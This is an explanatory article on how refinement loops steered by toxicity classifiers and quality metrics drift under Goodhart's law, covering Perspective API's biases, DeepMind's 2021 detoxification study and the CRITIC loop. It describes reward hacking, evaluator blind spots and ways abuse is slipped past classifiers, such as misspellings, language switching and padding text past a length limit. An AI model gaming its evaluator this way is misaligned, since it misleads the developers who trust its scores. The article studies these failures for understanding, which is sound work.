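# When a refinement loop is steered by automatic toxicity and quality scores: how the scores improve while the text gets worse

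## The loop, its evaluators and Goodhart's law

A refinement loop generates a text, has software score or criticise it, revises it in response, and repeats until a stopping rule is met. Developers use such loops to make the output of language models less offensive or better written without paying a person to read every draft. The software that scores the text, called the evaluator, may be a classifier, a reward model trained on human choices, or a second language model acting as judge. Its score is a proxy score because it stands in for the true objective, which is what the developers want, as careful human judgement would measure it.

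The proxy score and the true objective agree fairly well on ordinary text, which is why people use the evaluator. But a refinement loop searches for text that scores well, and the search can move away from ordinary text to drafts whose score has little to do with their merit. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

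### One comment through the loop

Suppose a resident writes under a newspaper article, "You clearly never read the budget, you idiot. The library loses a third of its money in March." A loop meant to make this comment civil takes it as the first draft and passes it to a toxicity classifier, a model trained on human labels to estimate, as a number between 0 and 1, how likely people are to judge a text rude, abusive or hateful. The loop turns this score into feedback for a reviser, usually a language model. The feedback may be the bare score, a written criticism, or a pointer to the offending words. (Google's interface definition for Perspective API, the best-known toxicity classifier, includes an option for scoring individual stretches of a comment, where the model can supply such scores.) The reviser writes a new draft and the classifier scores it, which completes one round. Under a threshold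 stopping rule, the loop stops once the score falls below a fixed value.

With a threshold of 0.10, and with scores invented for the illustration, the loop might run as follows.

| Round | Draft | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | You clearly never read the budget, you idiot. The library loses a third of its money in March. | 0.86 |
| 1 | You clearly never read the budget. The library loses a third of its money in March. | 0.38 |
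| 2 | Please look at the budget again. The library loses a third of its money in March. | 0.14 |
| 3 | Thank you for sharing your view of the budget. | 0.02 |

A human editor would have stopped after round 2, when the insult was gone and the comment's one fact was still there. The loop continued because the score of 0.14 was above the threshold of 0.10, and its last draft no longer mentions the library. That draft is a false pass, meaning that it meets the threshold but fails the true objective. It fails on meaning preservation, the degree to which a rewritten text still says what the original said. The classifier's low score is correct, since hardly any reader would find the draft rude, but it doesn't measure whether the text still mentions the library.

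Some newspapers have run a loop of this kind with a person as the reviser. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a documentation page for the commenting software Talk, describes a default threshold of 0.8 on Perspective's score. When a comment exceeds it, the software warns the commenter, who may edit the text. A revision below the threshold appears on the site, and one still above it goes to a human moderator. This design is much safer than the automatic version because the reviser knows what the comment was supposed to say and a moderator takes over after one failed round.

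### What a toxicity score measures

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 and has offered it for free ever since. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity and report finding 241 papers that use or study it. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make others leave the conversation. The API has separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and a few other attributes.

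The model learns this notion from labelled examples. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a training set of 38 million records, mostly English, which Jigsaw drew from real traffic and had human annotators label for toxicity. The network reads the raw bytes of a text and maps them to one value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)], where t is the target for a comment and p is the model's output. The loss is smallest when p equals t, so if t is the share of raters who called a comment toxic, the model learns to predict that share. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments* gives the same reading for a public data set in which 3 to 10 people rated each comment. In its example, if 7 out of 10 raters call a comment toxic, a system might predict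 a likelihood of 70%.

A score of 0.7 therefore estimates how likely readers are to find the text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the documentation of a related service, illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability of being unsafe, although many people would consider the second more severe. A loop that lowers the score makes readers less likely to object but doesn't necessarily reduce the harm, and a mildly worded threat can pass where a harmless swear word fails.

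The scores are only roughly probabilities. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised them against a data set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, a balance that no real forum has. If a score of 0.7 is literally the probability under an even split, the odds are 7 to 3 that the comment is toxic. In a forum where 5 comments in 100 are toxic, the prior odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, and Bayes' rule lowers the probability to about 11%. Hartmann and colleagues also describe thresholds such as the popular cut-off of 0.7 as ad hoc and often unreported.

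A text's score can also change when the text doesn't. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models, in which a later version of the API reclassified around 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. A loop that kept the same threshold would have become more lenient after the update.

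Readers also differ in what they find toxic, and an average of their ratings hides this. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people. They found that people from groups with a history of being harassed, such as LGBTQ+ people, were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic, as were people who had been harassed themselves. A text that the average rater finds acceptable may therefore still offend the people it is about.

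Conversation AI, the Jigsaw research effort behind Perspective, advised early on against using the service for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". It suggested uses that keep a person in charge, such as helping authors see their own text differently. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective stays active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will offer no direct help with migration. Jigsaw attributes the shutdown to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that researchers can still study it. The archive is of limited use for refinement loops because they produce new texts that it doesn't contain, so nobody will be able to rerun a loop built on Perspective after the shutdown.

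### Evaluators of quality

A loop can optimise for qualities other than low toxicity. Developers also want the text to be faithful, readable and useful, and they can score these qualities with several kinds of software, each of which misses something different.

Similarity metrics compare a text with a reference, which in a rewriting task is usually the original. BERTScore is a common example. It runs both texts through the language model BERT, which assigns each word or part of a word a vector that depends on its context. For every word in one text, the metric finds the most similar word in the other, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and averages these best matches. It does this in both directions and combines the two averages into one score. Synonyms can therefore count as matches, unlike in older metrics that count shared words. But because the score is an average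 over words, it can stay high when a single word reverses the meaning of a sentence, as in "The council approved the cut" and "The council never approved the cut". In detoxification, the metric also conflicts with the task, because the insult is part of the original and removing it lowers the similarity score.

Fluency measures are mostly based on perplexity. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability. Low perplexity means that the text was predictable to the model. Stock phrases are highly predictable, so "Thank you for sharing your view" scores very well even if it is unrelated to the comment it replaced. Calculating perplexity doesn't involve comparing the text with the original or checking its facts.

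Learned reward models come closer to an overall judgement. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The model then learns to give each answer a number r such that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). The reward doesn't account for anything the raters overlooked, such as a false claim that sounded right. The model may also pick up features that merely accompany good answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimisation against such models, gives length as an example. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores.

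A language-model judge needs no additional training. The developer writes instructions and a grading scale, and the model grades a draft or picks the better of two. This makes it the most flexible evaluator, but also the hardest to define precisely. The judge has only the text and what it learned in training, so it can grade how plausible a claim about the library budget is, but it cannot check the claim without the budget. The instructions also define quality. Hartmann and colleagues note that when a written policy steers a classifier, whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition, and that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. They ask researchers who use a language model to judge toxicity to disclose its settings and instructions.

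Combining evaluators closes some of these gaps. A similarity metric, for example, would have given the third draft of the library comment a low score. But a sum of scores or a set of thresholds is still a proxy, and a text can fail in a way that none of the evaluators measures.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's own formulation was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Most people quote a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither explains how this happens. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. They write G for the goal and M for the metric, and consider a regulator who cannot observe G and so accepts only states in which M reaches some threshold c. A loop that stops once the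 score reaches a threshold works almost exactly this way, with M as the classifier's score, inverted so that higher means more civil.

Regressional Goodhart requires only imperfect measurement. If M is G plus some noise, then selecting for high M selects both for high G and for noise that happens to raise M. If a model writes fifty polite versions of the library comment and the loop keeps the one with the lowest toxicity score, that version is probably among the more civil ones. But the classifier probably also underestimates its rudeness, so readers will on average like it less than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, calls it the easiest form to beat, because someone who knows the size of the noise can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how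 far to discount the score.

Discounting fails when optimisation moves outside the range in which the relationship between M and G was observed, a problem called extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes. The metric may rest on a simplified model that was accurate enough for ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when a storm is stronger than a wind gauge was designed to measure. Perspective is an example of the second cause. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scored only the first 501 characters of each input, so the score depended on the whole text only for comments up to that length. A loop that kept adding polite preambles would eventually push the insult past that limit, and the score would drop even though the text was as insulting as before.

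Causal Goodhart concerns interventions. M and G may be correlated because something else drives both, and then changing M directly does nothing for G. Toxicity classifiers provide a well-documented example. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that users of Perspective found harmless comments with high scores, and that an audit then found that most training comments with terms for race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. Abusive writers name the groups they attack, so the names and the abuse occur together. A set of Jigsaw slides shows a naively trained model giving "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity of 0.82. The effect varied with the training data. AlgorithmWatch, in *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, reported that a sentence introducing the writer's story "as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German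 and 5% in French.

The easiest way for a refinement loop to lower such a score is to delete the name of the group. If the comment was harmless, the edit removes what its author wanted to say about himself. If it was an attack, the loop can replace the name with "those people", and the comment is still an attack.

The fourth variant, adversarial Goodhart, requires a second agent that has its own goals and knows or learns the metric. Lees and colleagues list misspellings, emojis and obfuscation as common ways to get abuse past a classifier, and built their byte-level model partly in response. Changing the language can also work. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Manheim and Garrabrant also classify as adversarial the cases in which the regulator creates the opponent by offering a reward based on the metric. They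 call these cobra effects, after a possibly invented story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. A reviser that developers train with the toxicity score as its reward is in the same position as the breeders. Whether it manipulates the evaluator depends on its abilities, and in 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered the models in its own experiments too weak to do so.

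The four mechanisms often operate together and can be hard to tell apart in a single bad draft, but different remedies help with each. Using more raters per comment reduces the noise behind the regressional kind, but would have done nothing about the 501 characters.

### The best of a hundred drafts

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the damage from selection alone is simple to calculate. Suppose each draft has a true quality G and the evaluator gives it a score M = G + E, where the error E is independent of G. G and E both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so an average draft has quality 0 and the evaluator's error varies as much as the drafts' quality. Best-of-N selection draws N drafts and keeps the one with the highest proxy score M.

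The variances of G and E add up to 2, so M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 independent standard normal values is 2.51 on average, so the winning score is about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5. Since G and E have the same distribution and enter M in the same way, each contributes half of any score on average. The winner's quality and error are therefore both about 1.8.

| Drafts (N) | Proxy score of the winner | True quality of the winner |
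|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Anyone who treats the score as the quality overestimates the winner by a factor of two, and the absolute gap widens as N increases. But quality never falls, even with a noisier evaluator. If the error has twice the standard deviation, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts scores 5.6 and has a quality of only 1.1, which is still better than a random draft. With normal, independent errors, optimising harder is wasteful at worst. The drafts in a refinement loop are not independent, however, because feedback steers each revision toward a better score, so a few rounds may exert as much optimisation pressure as a large N.

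Quality can fall if we add to the model an error that is usually small and occasionally enormous. Suppose that one draft in a thousand hits a blind spot of the evaluator and receives ten extra points. Among 100 drafts this is rare, and the winner's average quality is about 1.6. Among 1,000 drafts the chance of at least one hit is 63%. Such a draft wins almost every time, and because the blind spot has nothing to do with quality, a lone hit is on average no better than a draft picked at random. The winner's expected quality therefore drops to about 1.0. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the general case, also with M = G + error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, the effect is strong, and among the top values of M a higher score goes with lower quality.

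Independent errors can at most reduce the winner to the quality of a random draft. For it to end up worse, the score has to trade off against something people value. Let x be the amount of rewriting, and suppose each unit raises the civility score M by one, so that M = x. Readers value civility too, but the text loses meaning at an accelerating rate, so its quality is G = x − x²/4. For small x, M and G are almost the same. Quality peaks at x = 2, returns to its starting value at x = 4, and then falls below it. The library comment followed this path, since it lost no meaning when "you idiot" was dropped but had none left after the last edit. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same pattern under extremal Goodhart, in which a squared term too small to notice in the observed range dominates outside it.

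Over-optimisation means continuing past the peak. Experiments with learned reward models have traced a similar rise and fall. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises because the loop exploits an error in the evaluator, such as the blind spot. The proxy score climbs at the same rate before and after the peak, so finding the peak takes a held-out evaluator, meaning a scorer or a panel of people that the loop never optimises against.

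## DeepMind's 2021 study of detoxified language models

In 2021, when most language models just continued a user's text, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind published *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They combined several methods to bring a model's toxicity scores close to zero, then had people rate what it wrote. The raters agreed that the text had become less toxic. But most of the outputs that still had high scores were harmless, and the model had become worse at predicting text, especially text by and about minorities.

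One of the three methods is a refinement loop that makes a new random attempt instead of revising the draft. The other two, which also don't revise drafts, use a toxicity score earlier, either to select the training data or to steer the model while it writes.

### Three ways to lower the score

The model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a collection of about 365 million web documents. C4 was already fairly clean. Its creators had filtered it with a list of insults, slurs and vulgar words, and only 0.6% of its documents had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more.

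For the first intervention, Welbl and colleagues trained the model from scratch on only documents with a toxicity score no higher than a threshold. They tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. These thresholds are far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that the paper gives as the advisable range for moderating comments. If we read the score as a probability, the strictest filter removes a document scoring 0.06, which 94 readers in 100 would find harmless.

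The second intervention leaves the model as it is and filters its output. The system generates a continuation, and a toxicity classifier scores it. The system returns the text if the score is below 0.01 and otherwise tries again. After four failures, it returns the continuation with the lowest score. Welbl and colleagues used a classifier other than Perspective so that they could evaluate the results with Perspective. Perspective is therefore a more independent check on this output filter than on the training filter. However, the classifier probably shares some of Perspective's errors because it was trained on a Jigsaw data set of online comments.

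The third intervention, PPLM (plug and play language models), acts while the model is generating text. A small classifier uses the model's internal activations to estimate how toxic the text is becoming. Before each new token (a word or part of a word), PPLM calculates which change in the activations would lower that estimate, then shifts them in that direction several times. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the new token probabilities have moved from the original model's, keeps the changes small.

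### From 0.87 to 0.08

The study measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings, or prompts, some toxic and some not. The model writes 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores each continuation for toxicity. The benchmark has two metrics. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the prompts. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores above 0.5.

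On toxic prompts, the original model had a probability of toxicity of 0.87. PPLM alone reduced it to 0.76, the strictest training filter to 0.41 and redrawing to 0.31. The strictest filter and redrawing together reduced it to 0.08. Adding PPLM didn't lower it further, but did lower expected maximum toxicity from 0.28 to 0.25. On non-toxic prompts, the combination reduced the probability from 0.44 to 0.01. The best earlier result on toxic prompts was 0.49, from GPT-2 with PPLM.

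Because both metrics depend on the most toxic of 25 continuations, they are much higher than they would be for a single continuation. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, a probability of 0.87 would mean that about 8% of individual continuations score above 0.5, and 0.08 would mean about 0.3%. Welbl and colleagues doubted that improving an imperfect classifier's score beyond that level would mean much.

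### What human raters found

The researchers therefore had annotators read 300 continuations from each version of the model. At least three people judged whether each text added to the toxicity of its prompt. Texts with high toxicity scores had become rare, so the researchers oversampled them and weighted the results to correct for this.

The annotators confirmed that the interventions worked. Versions with lower Perspective scores also had lower human toxicity ratings, with few exceptions. This was also true for African-American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Under the strictest training filter, the average human toxicity rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 when the prompts were tweets in this dialect, and from 0.10 to 0.04 when they were tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. With 100 texts per setting, the standard errors are 0.02 to 0.04, too large to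 rank the dialects. However, Perspective scores still showed a higher probability of toxicity after African-American English prompts (0.22 against 0.14), which made the detoxified model look less fair than the annotators found it.

Detoxification also did little harm to the quality of individual texts. On scales from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.98 for grammar, 0.98 for comprehensibility and 0.92 for staying consistent with the prompt in topic and style. Grammar and comprehensibility stayed at 0.97 or above under every intervention. Consistency fell to 0.89 at worst, and the largest change was an improvement, to 0.96 with PPLM. That score is somewhat inflated because the researchers discarded PPLM's most repetitive outputs before the rating. Even so, someone who read a few outputs of each version would hardly have noticed a loss of quality.

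Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, human annotators found far fewer toxic texts than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the interventions became stronger. After strong intervention, most of these texts were false positives. The paper's examples include a description of a Belgian-style ale that scored 0.90 and a text about learning the double bass and the bassoon that scored 0.95. With all three interventions combined, only three texts scored in this range, so the estimate for that version is very rough.

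Detoxification can make a larger share of a classifier's flags wrong even if the classifier gets no worse. In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 0.5% of harmless ones. If 5% of 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 400 toxic texts and about 48 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in nine is wrong. If detoxification then cuts the toxic share to 0.1%, it flags 8 toxic texts and 50 harmless ones, so roughly six flags in seven are wrong. The language model has improved, but lowering the score further will mostly suppress harmless text.

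The errors were concentrated in certain topics. In the original model's output, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all texts and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For the model with the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers looked at 50 of these texts and judged 34% toxic, 32% false positives and 34% unclear. But if a developer had kept optimising this model against Perspective, much of the further optimisation would have acted against the word "gay".

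### What the training filter cost

Welbl and colleagues used LAMBADA to test what a model has failed to learn, which ratings of short continuations don't show. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict a word that depends on a long stretch of preceding text.

| Training filter | Documents kept | Probability of toxicity (toxic prompts) | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.87 | 50.1% |
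| 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 34.9% |

The mildest filter achieved more than half of the total reduction in toxicity and lowered accuracy by less than two points, while tightening the filter from 0.1 to 0.05 lowered it by nine. A developer could also have combined the mildest filter with redrawing, which gave a probability of toxicity of 0.16. The large drop in accuracy therefore came from the final reductions in toxicity rather than from detoxification as such.

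The model's loss also got worse. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower value means better predictions. With the strictest filter, the loss on ordinary C4 text rose to roughly that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of the size. Loss rose by 0.9 on the documents most likely to be toxic, largely as intended, but also by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic, which is an increase in perplexity of about 19%.

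Some of this damage may come from training on less varied data. The study did not include a model trained on a random 22% of C4, which would have separated this effect from that of the toxicity filter, although Welbl and colleagues saw no signs that the smaller data sets led to overfitting.

Filtering raised the loss more for some groups than for others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the original model had almost the same loss for men and women (3.412 and 3.414), but the filtered models had a higher loss for women. Among four ethnic groups in the United States, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Filtering therefore created a disadvantage that the original model didn't have. The original model's loss was already higher on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on White-Aligned tweets (4.77), and filtering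 widened that gap.

### Minority dialects and the origin of the bias

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, reached the same conclusion in the same year with a smaller model, GPT-2 medium. They tested PPLM, redrawing (drawing ten outputs and keeping the least toxic), continued training on non-toxic text, and GeDi, which adjusts the model's word probabilities using those of a second, smaller model. Their test set paired non-toxic tweets in African-American English with equivalents in White-Aligned English, so each pair differed in dialect but hardly in content. They also used a set of non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities.

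With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on those that mentioned minority identities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and at high GeDi strengths it was almost 400 times as high. GeDi's default strength made perplexity nearly infinite, so the factor of 400 comes from a method that was already failing. But the gap also grew with strength for the other methods.

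Crowdworkers then compared continuations from each detoxified model with those from the original GPT-2. They judged the continuations from every detoxified model less toxic, but those from most of the models less fluent. Quality was consistently lower when the prompt was in African-American English. The detoxified models also tended to change the subject.

This result can be reconciled with DeepMind's stable quality ratings because the two studies collected and grouped their ratings differently. Xu and colleagues had workers choose the better of two texts, which brings out small differences, and they split the results by dialect. DeepMind's raters scored each text on its own, and the quality ratings covered RealToxicityPrompts as a whole, so a decline in only one dialect could easily have disappeared in the average.

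Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the labelled data behind all four methods. They attribute it partly to sampling, which ties the names of minority groups to abuse, as in Perspective's training comments, and partly to annotators who don't know African-American English and misjudge it as rude. A 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues supports the second explanation. Annotators who learned the likely dialect of a tweet were significantly less likely to call it offensive, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on automated moderation. In the DeepMind study, Perspective gave 27.9% of African-American English tweets a score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of White-Aligned ones, so a filter with any threshold near 0.5 removes tweets in the dialect at nearly twice the rate.

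### Why a small increase in loss proves little

Both studies measured bias mainly through loss or perplexity. Large gaps in these measures are good evidence of harm, but small gaps are not good evidence of its absence. Welbl and colleagues proved why this is so for redrawing.

Consider a system that draws a document x from a model, returns it if a classifier passes it, and otherwise returns it only with a small probability ε. If it doesn't return the document, it draws again. (The small probability guarantees that the system eventually stops.) Let p(x) be the probability that the original model produces x, and let c(x) be the chance that the system accepts it, which is 1 for a pass and ε for a fail. The probability that the filtered system returns x is then

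q(x) = p(x) · c(x) / Z,

where Z is the overall share of draws that the system accepts. Z is at most 1 and c(x) is at least ε, so q(x) can never be smaller than ε · p(x). To turn this into a loss per token, we take the negative logarithm and divide by the number of tokens n:

loss after filtering ≤ loss before filtering + (−ln ε) / n.

One example in the paper is an absurdly biased classifier that fails every text about actresses. If ε is one in 100 million, a system using this classifier will almost never return a text about an actress unless the model writes about little else. Yet −ln ε is only 18.4, so for a document of 500 tokens the loss per token rises by at most 0.037. The strictest training filter raised the loss by 0.17 even on the most harmless web pages. Measured by loss, a system that has practically stopped mentioning actresses therefore looks much less damaged than a model that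 predicts slightly worse everywhere.

Filtering makes a whole document rarer, and the loss spreads this one-time penalty over all of its tokens. The logarithm shrinks the penalty further. Reducing ε from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million only doubles the bound.

The system in the DeepMind experiments differed slightly in that it made at most four draws. For pure best-of-N selection with four draws, Welbl and colleagues calculated that the loss rose by no more than 0.09 to 0.13 for any of the gender and ethnic groups they tested. Given the proof, these small, similar increases are not evidence that redrawing treats all groups alike. Xu and colleagues left redrawing out of their perplexity comparison because it acts only after the model has generated the text. For a loop that filters finished texts, a more direct test is to count, for example, how often the texts mention each group before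 and after filtering.

Welbl and colleagues advise the same caution with training filters. If a new model learned perfectly from the output of a filtered system, it would inherit the system's biases along with its small loss gaps.

### Classifiers and filters since 2021

Most of the newer evidence concerns classifiers and data filters rather than models detoxified with them. Some of it is favourable to Perspective. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. When they changed only the group term in a sentence, "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average compared with the majority-group term. Perspective relied on such terms less than its competitors. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 6% of the false positives the researchers examined for Perspective, and 15% to 27%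 for the other four services.

On ToxiGen, a set of mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. A refinement loop that relied on Perspective would have let most of the hateful texts through.

The choice of threshold can bring back the old problem. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) tested hate speech detectors on text written by language models, which is also what a refinement loop produces. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508. Nearly all of the labels used to judge the detectors came from a language model, GPT-5-mini, which agreed with human annotators in about 88% of the cases they checked. Becker and colleagues suspect that their choice of thresholds caused the result, because the original benchmark's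 results did not show this pattern.

If so, the same classifier can look fair or badly biased depending on the cut-off. The DeepMind study filtered at scores of 0.05 to 0.2, and Welbl and colleagues point out that Jigsaw concentrated its efforts to reduce bias on higher scores. Their experiment may therefore have used Perspective where it was least fair.

Other studies find that classifiers misclassify some slang and quotation. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a data set of queer slang used harmlessly, reports false positive rates of 7.8% for the classifier that filtered the Dolma training corpus and 31.2% for HateBERT, a model specialised in hate speech. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) compares Perspective's scores with human annotations of slurs. Some of the largest disagreements are over posts that quote abuse, reclaim a slur or paraphrase a song lyric. Classifiers can also misclassify plain factual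 statements. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) cites a news sentence in RealToxicityPrompts about racial disparities in arrest figures, which Perspective scored at 0.51 as an attack on identity.

Developers of newer models use different software for these tasks, but it has similar biases. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's input and output. All three guardrails and one of the filters flagged sentences that mention transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences that mention cisgender people. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged 38.1% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Another filter, a list of slurs, showed the opposite pattern because it contained no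 terms for transgender people.

Every sentence in this comparison had been flagged by at least one filter, so the absolute rates are far higher than on ordinary text. Two annotators would have kept about nine in ten of the flagged sentences they read, but the sample was only 500 sentences and deliberately included many on which the systems disagreed.

Dialect bias also appears in the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models match human preferences 4% less accurately on African-American English and often score it lower than equivalent mainstream text. But not every safety measure makes such differences worse. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) finds that an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B varies its style more with the user's dialect than the ordinary version does.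 That comparison covers only one model and how it answers questions, so it doesn't directly conflict with the findings on filtered training data.

Later experiments support the finding that detoxification weakens a model's abilities. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided a weakness in the DeepMind design by keeping the amount of clean text constant. They trained models of about one billion parameters on C4 and added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the data. A moderate amount improved the models' general knowledge, and adding more made them better at recognising toxicity.

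The models also wrote more toxic text. But when Li and colleagues steered the activations away from toxicity during generation, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than the one trained on C4 alone. They attribute this to a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes a model easier to steer away from it without disturbing anything else. The result comes from small models and reverses when the share of 4chan text gets too high. If it holds for larger models, the strictest training filters in the DeepMind study removed examples that could have helped the model avoid toxic language.

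## CRITIC: rewriting until Perspective API reports less than 10% toxicity

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) lets a language model check its drafts with outside tools and correct them without further training. It uses Google search for factual questions, a Python interpreter for maths problems and Perspective API for offensive text. Perspective API both guides the rewriting and evaluates the result, whereas DeepMind's researchers, two years earlier, had used one classifier to filter a model's output and another to evaluate it. The *CRITIC* experiments ran between January and April 2023. Those on toxicity used text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, which was then the model behind ChatGPT. Both models are now several generations old.

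### A score as a one-line critique

The model continues the beginning of a sentence, and Perspective scores the continuation for overall toxicity and six attributes. The loop puts the highest attribute score into a template to produce a critique such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The model reads this critique, along with three worked examples, and writes a different continuation. The loop stops when overall toxicity falls below 10%, or after four rounds.

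In one of the paper's success cases, the prompt describes people who make a show of not eating meat. The first continuation calls them hypocrites and scored 0.521 for toxicity. In the rewrite, they eat meat when nobody is looking, and the score fell to 0.066. The rewrite makes the same accusation without the insult, as a human editor might have done.

The paper's failure case begins with the Darwin Awards, a mock honour for people who die through their own stupidity, and the continuation mentions a man in Belgium who was killed. It scored 0.339, with threat as the highest attribute. In the first round the model repeated the text unchanged. In the second it replaced "killed" with "down it", which makes no sense, but the score fell to 0.255, which was logged as a reduction. The next critique reported 32% flirtation, although nothing in the text is flirtatious, and the resulting rewrite scored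 0.629.

The worked examples in the prompt include rewrites that a reader would reject. In one, a speaker calls genetically modified organisms humanity's mortal enemy, and in the rewrite he praises the "wonderful food options" they create. This is acceptable in CRITIC's task because the prompt asks for a new continuation and forbids repeating the old one, so there is no author whose meaning the model has to preserve. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether refinement preserves meaning. But reusing these instructions on the library comment would encourage the model to leave out the mention of the budget.

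### Results with and without the API

Gou and colleagues tested the loop on 1,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt and the same two toxicity metrics as the DeepMind study. They measured fluency as perplexity under text-davinci-003, and diversity as dist-2 and dist-3, the shares of two-word and three-word sequences that are distinct. In the runs without the API, the model estimated the toxicity of its own text.

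| Model and loop | Expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity | dist-2 | dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no loop | 0.344 | 0.210 | 13.97 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| with Perspective | 0.180 | 0.045 | 14.43 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| without Perspective | 0.353 | 0.227 | 15.16 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT, no loop | 0.325 | 0.192 | 14.54 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| with Perspective | 0.173 | 0.040 | 15.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
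| without Perspective | 0.339 | 0.223 | 17.33 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

For ChatGPT, 192 of the 1,000 prompts led to at least one continuation with a toxicity score above 0.5 before the loop and 40 did afterwards, a 79.2% drop in the probability of toxicity. Perplexity rose by about 8% and diversity hardly changed. Two or three rounds typically brought most of the benefit.

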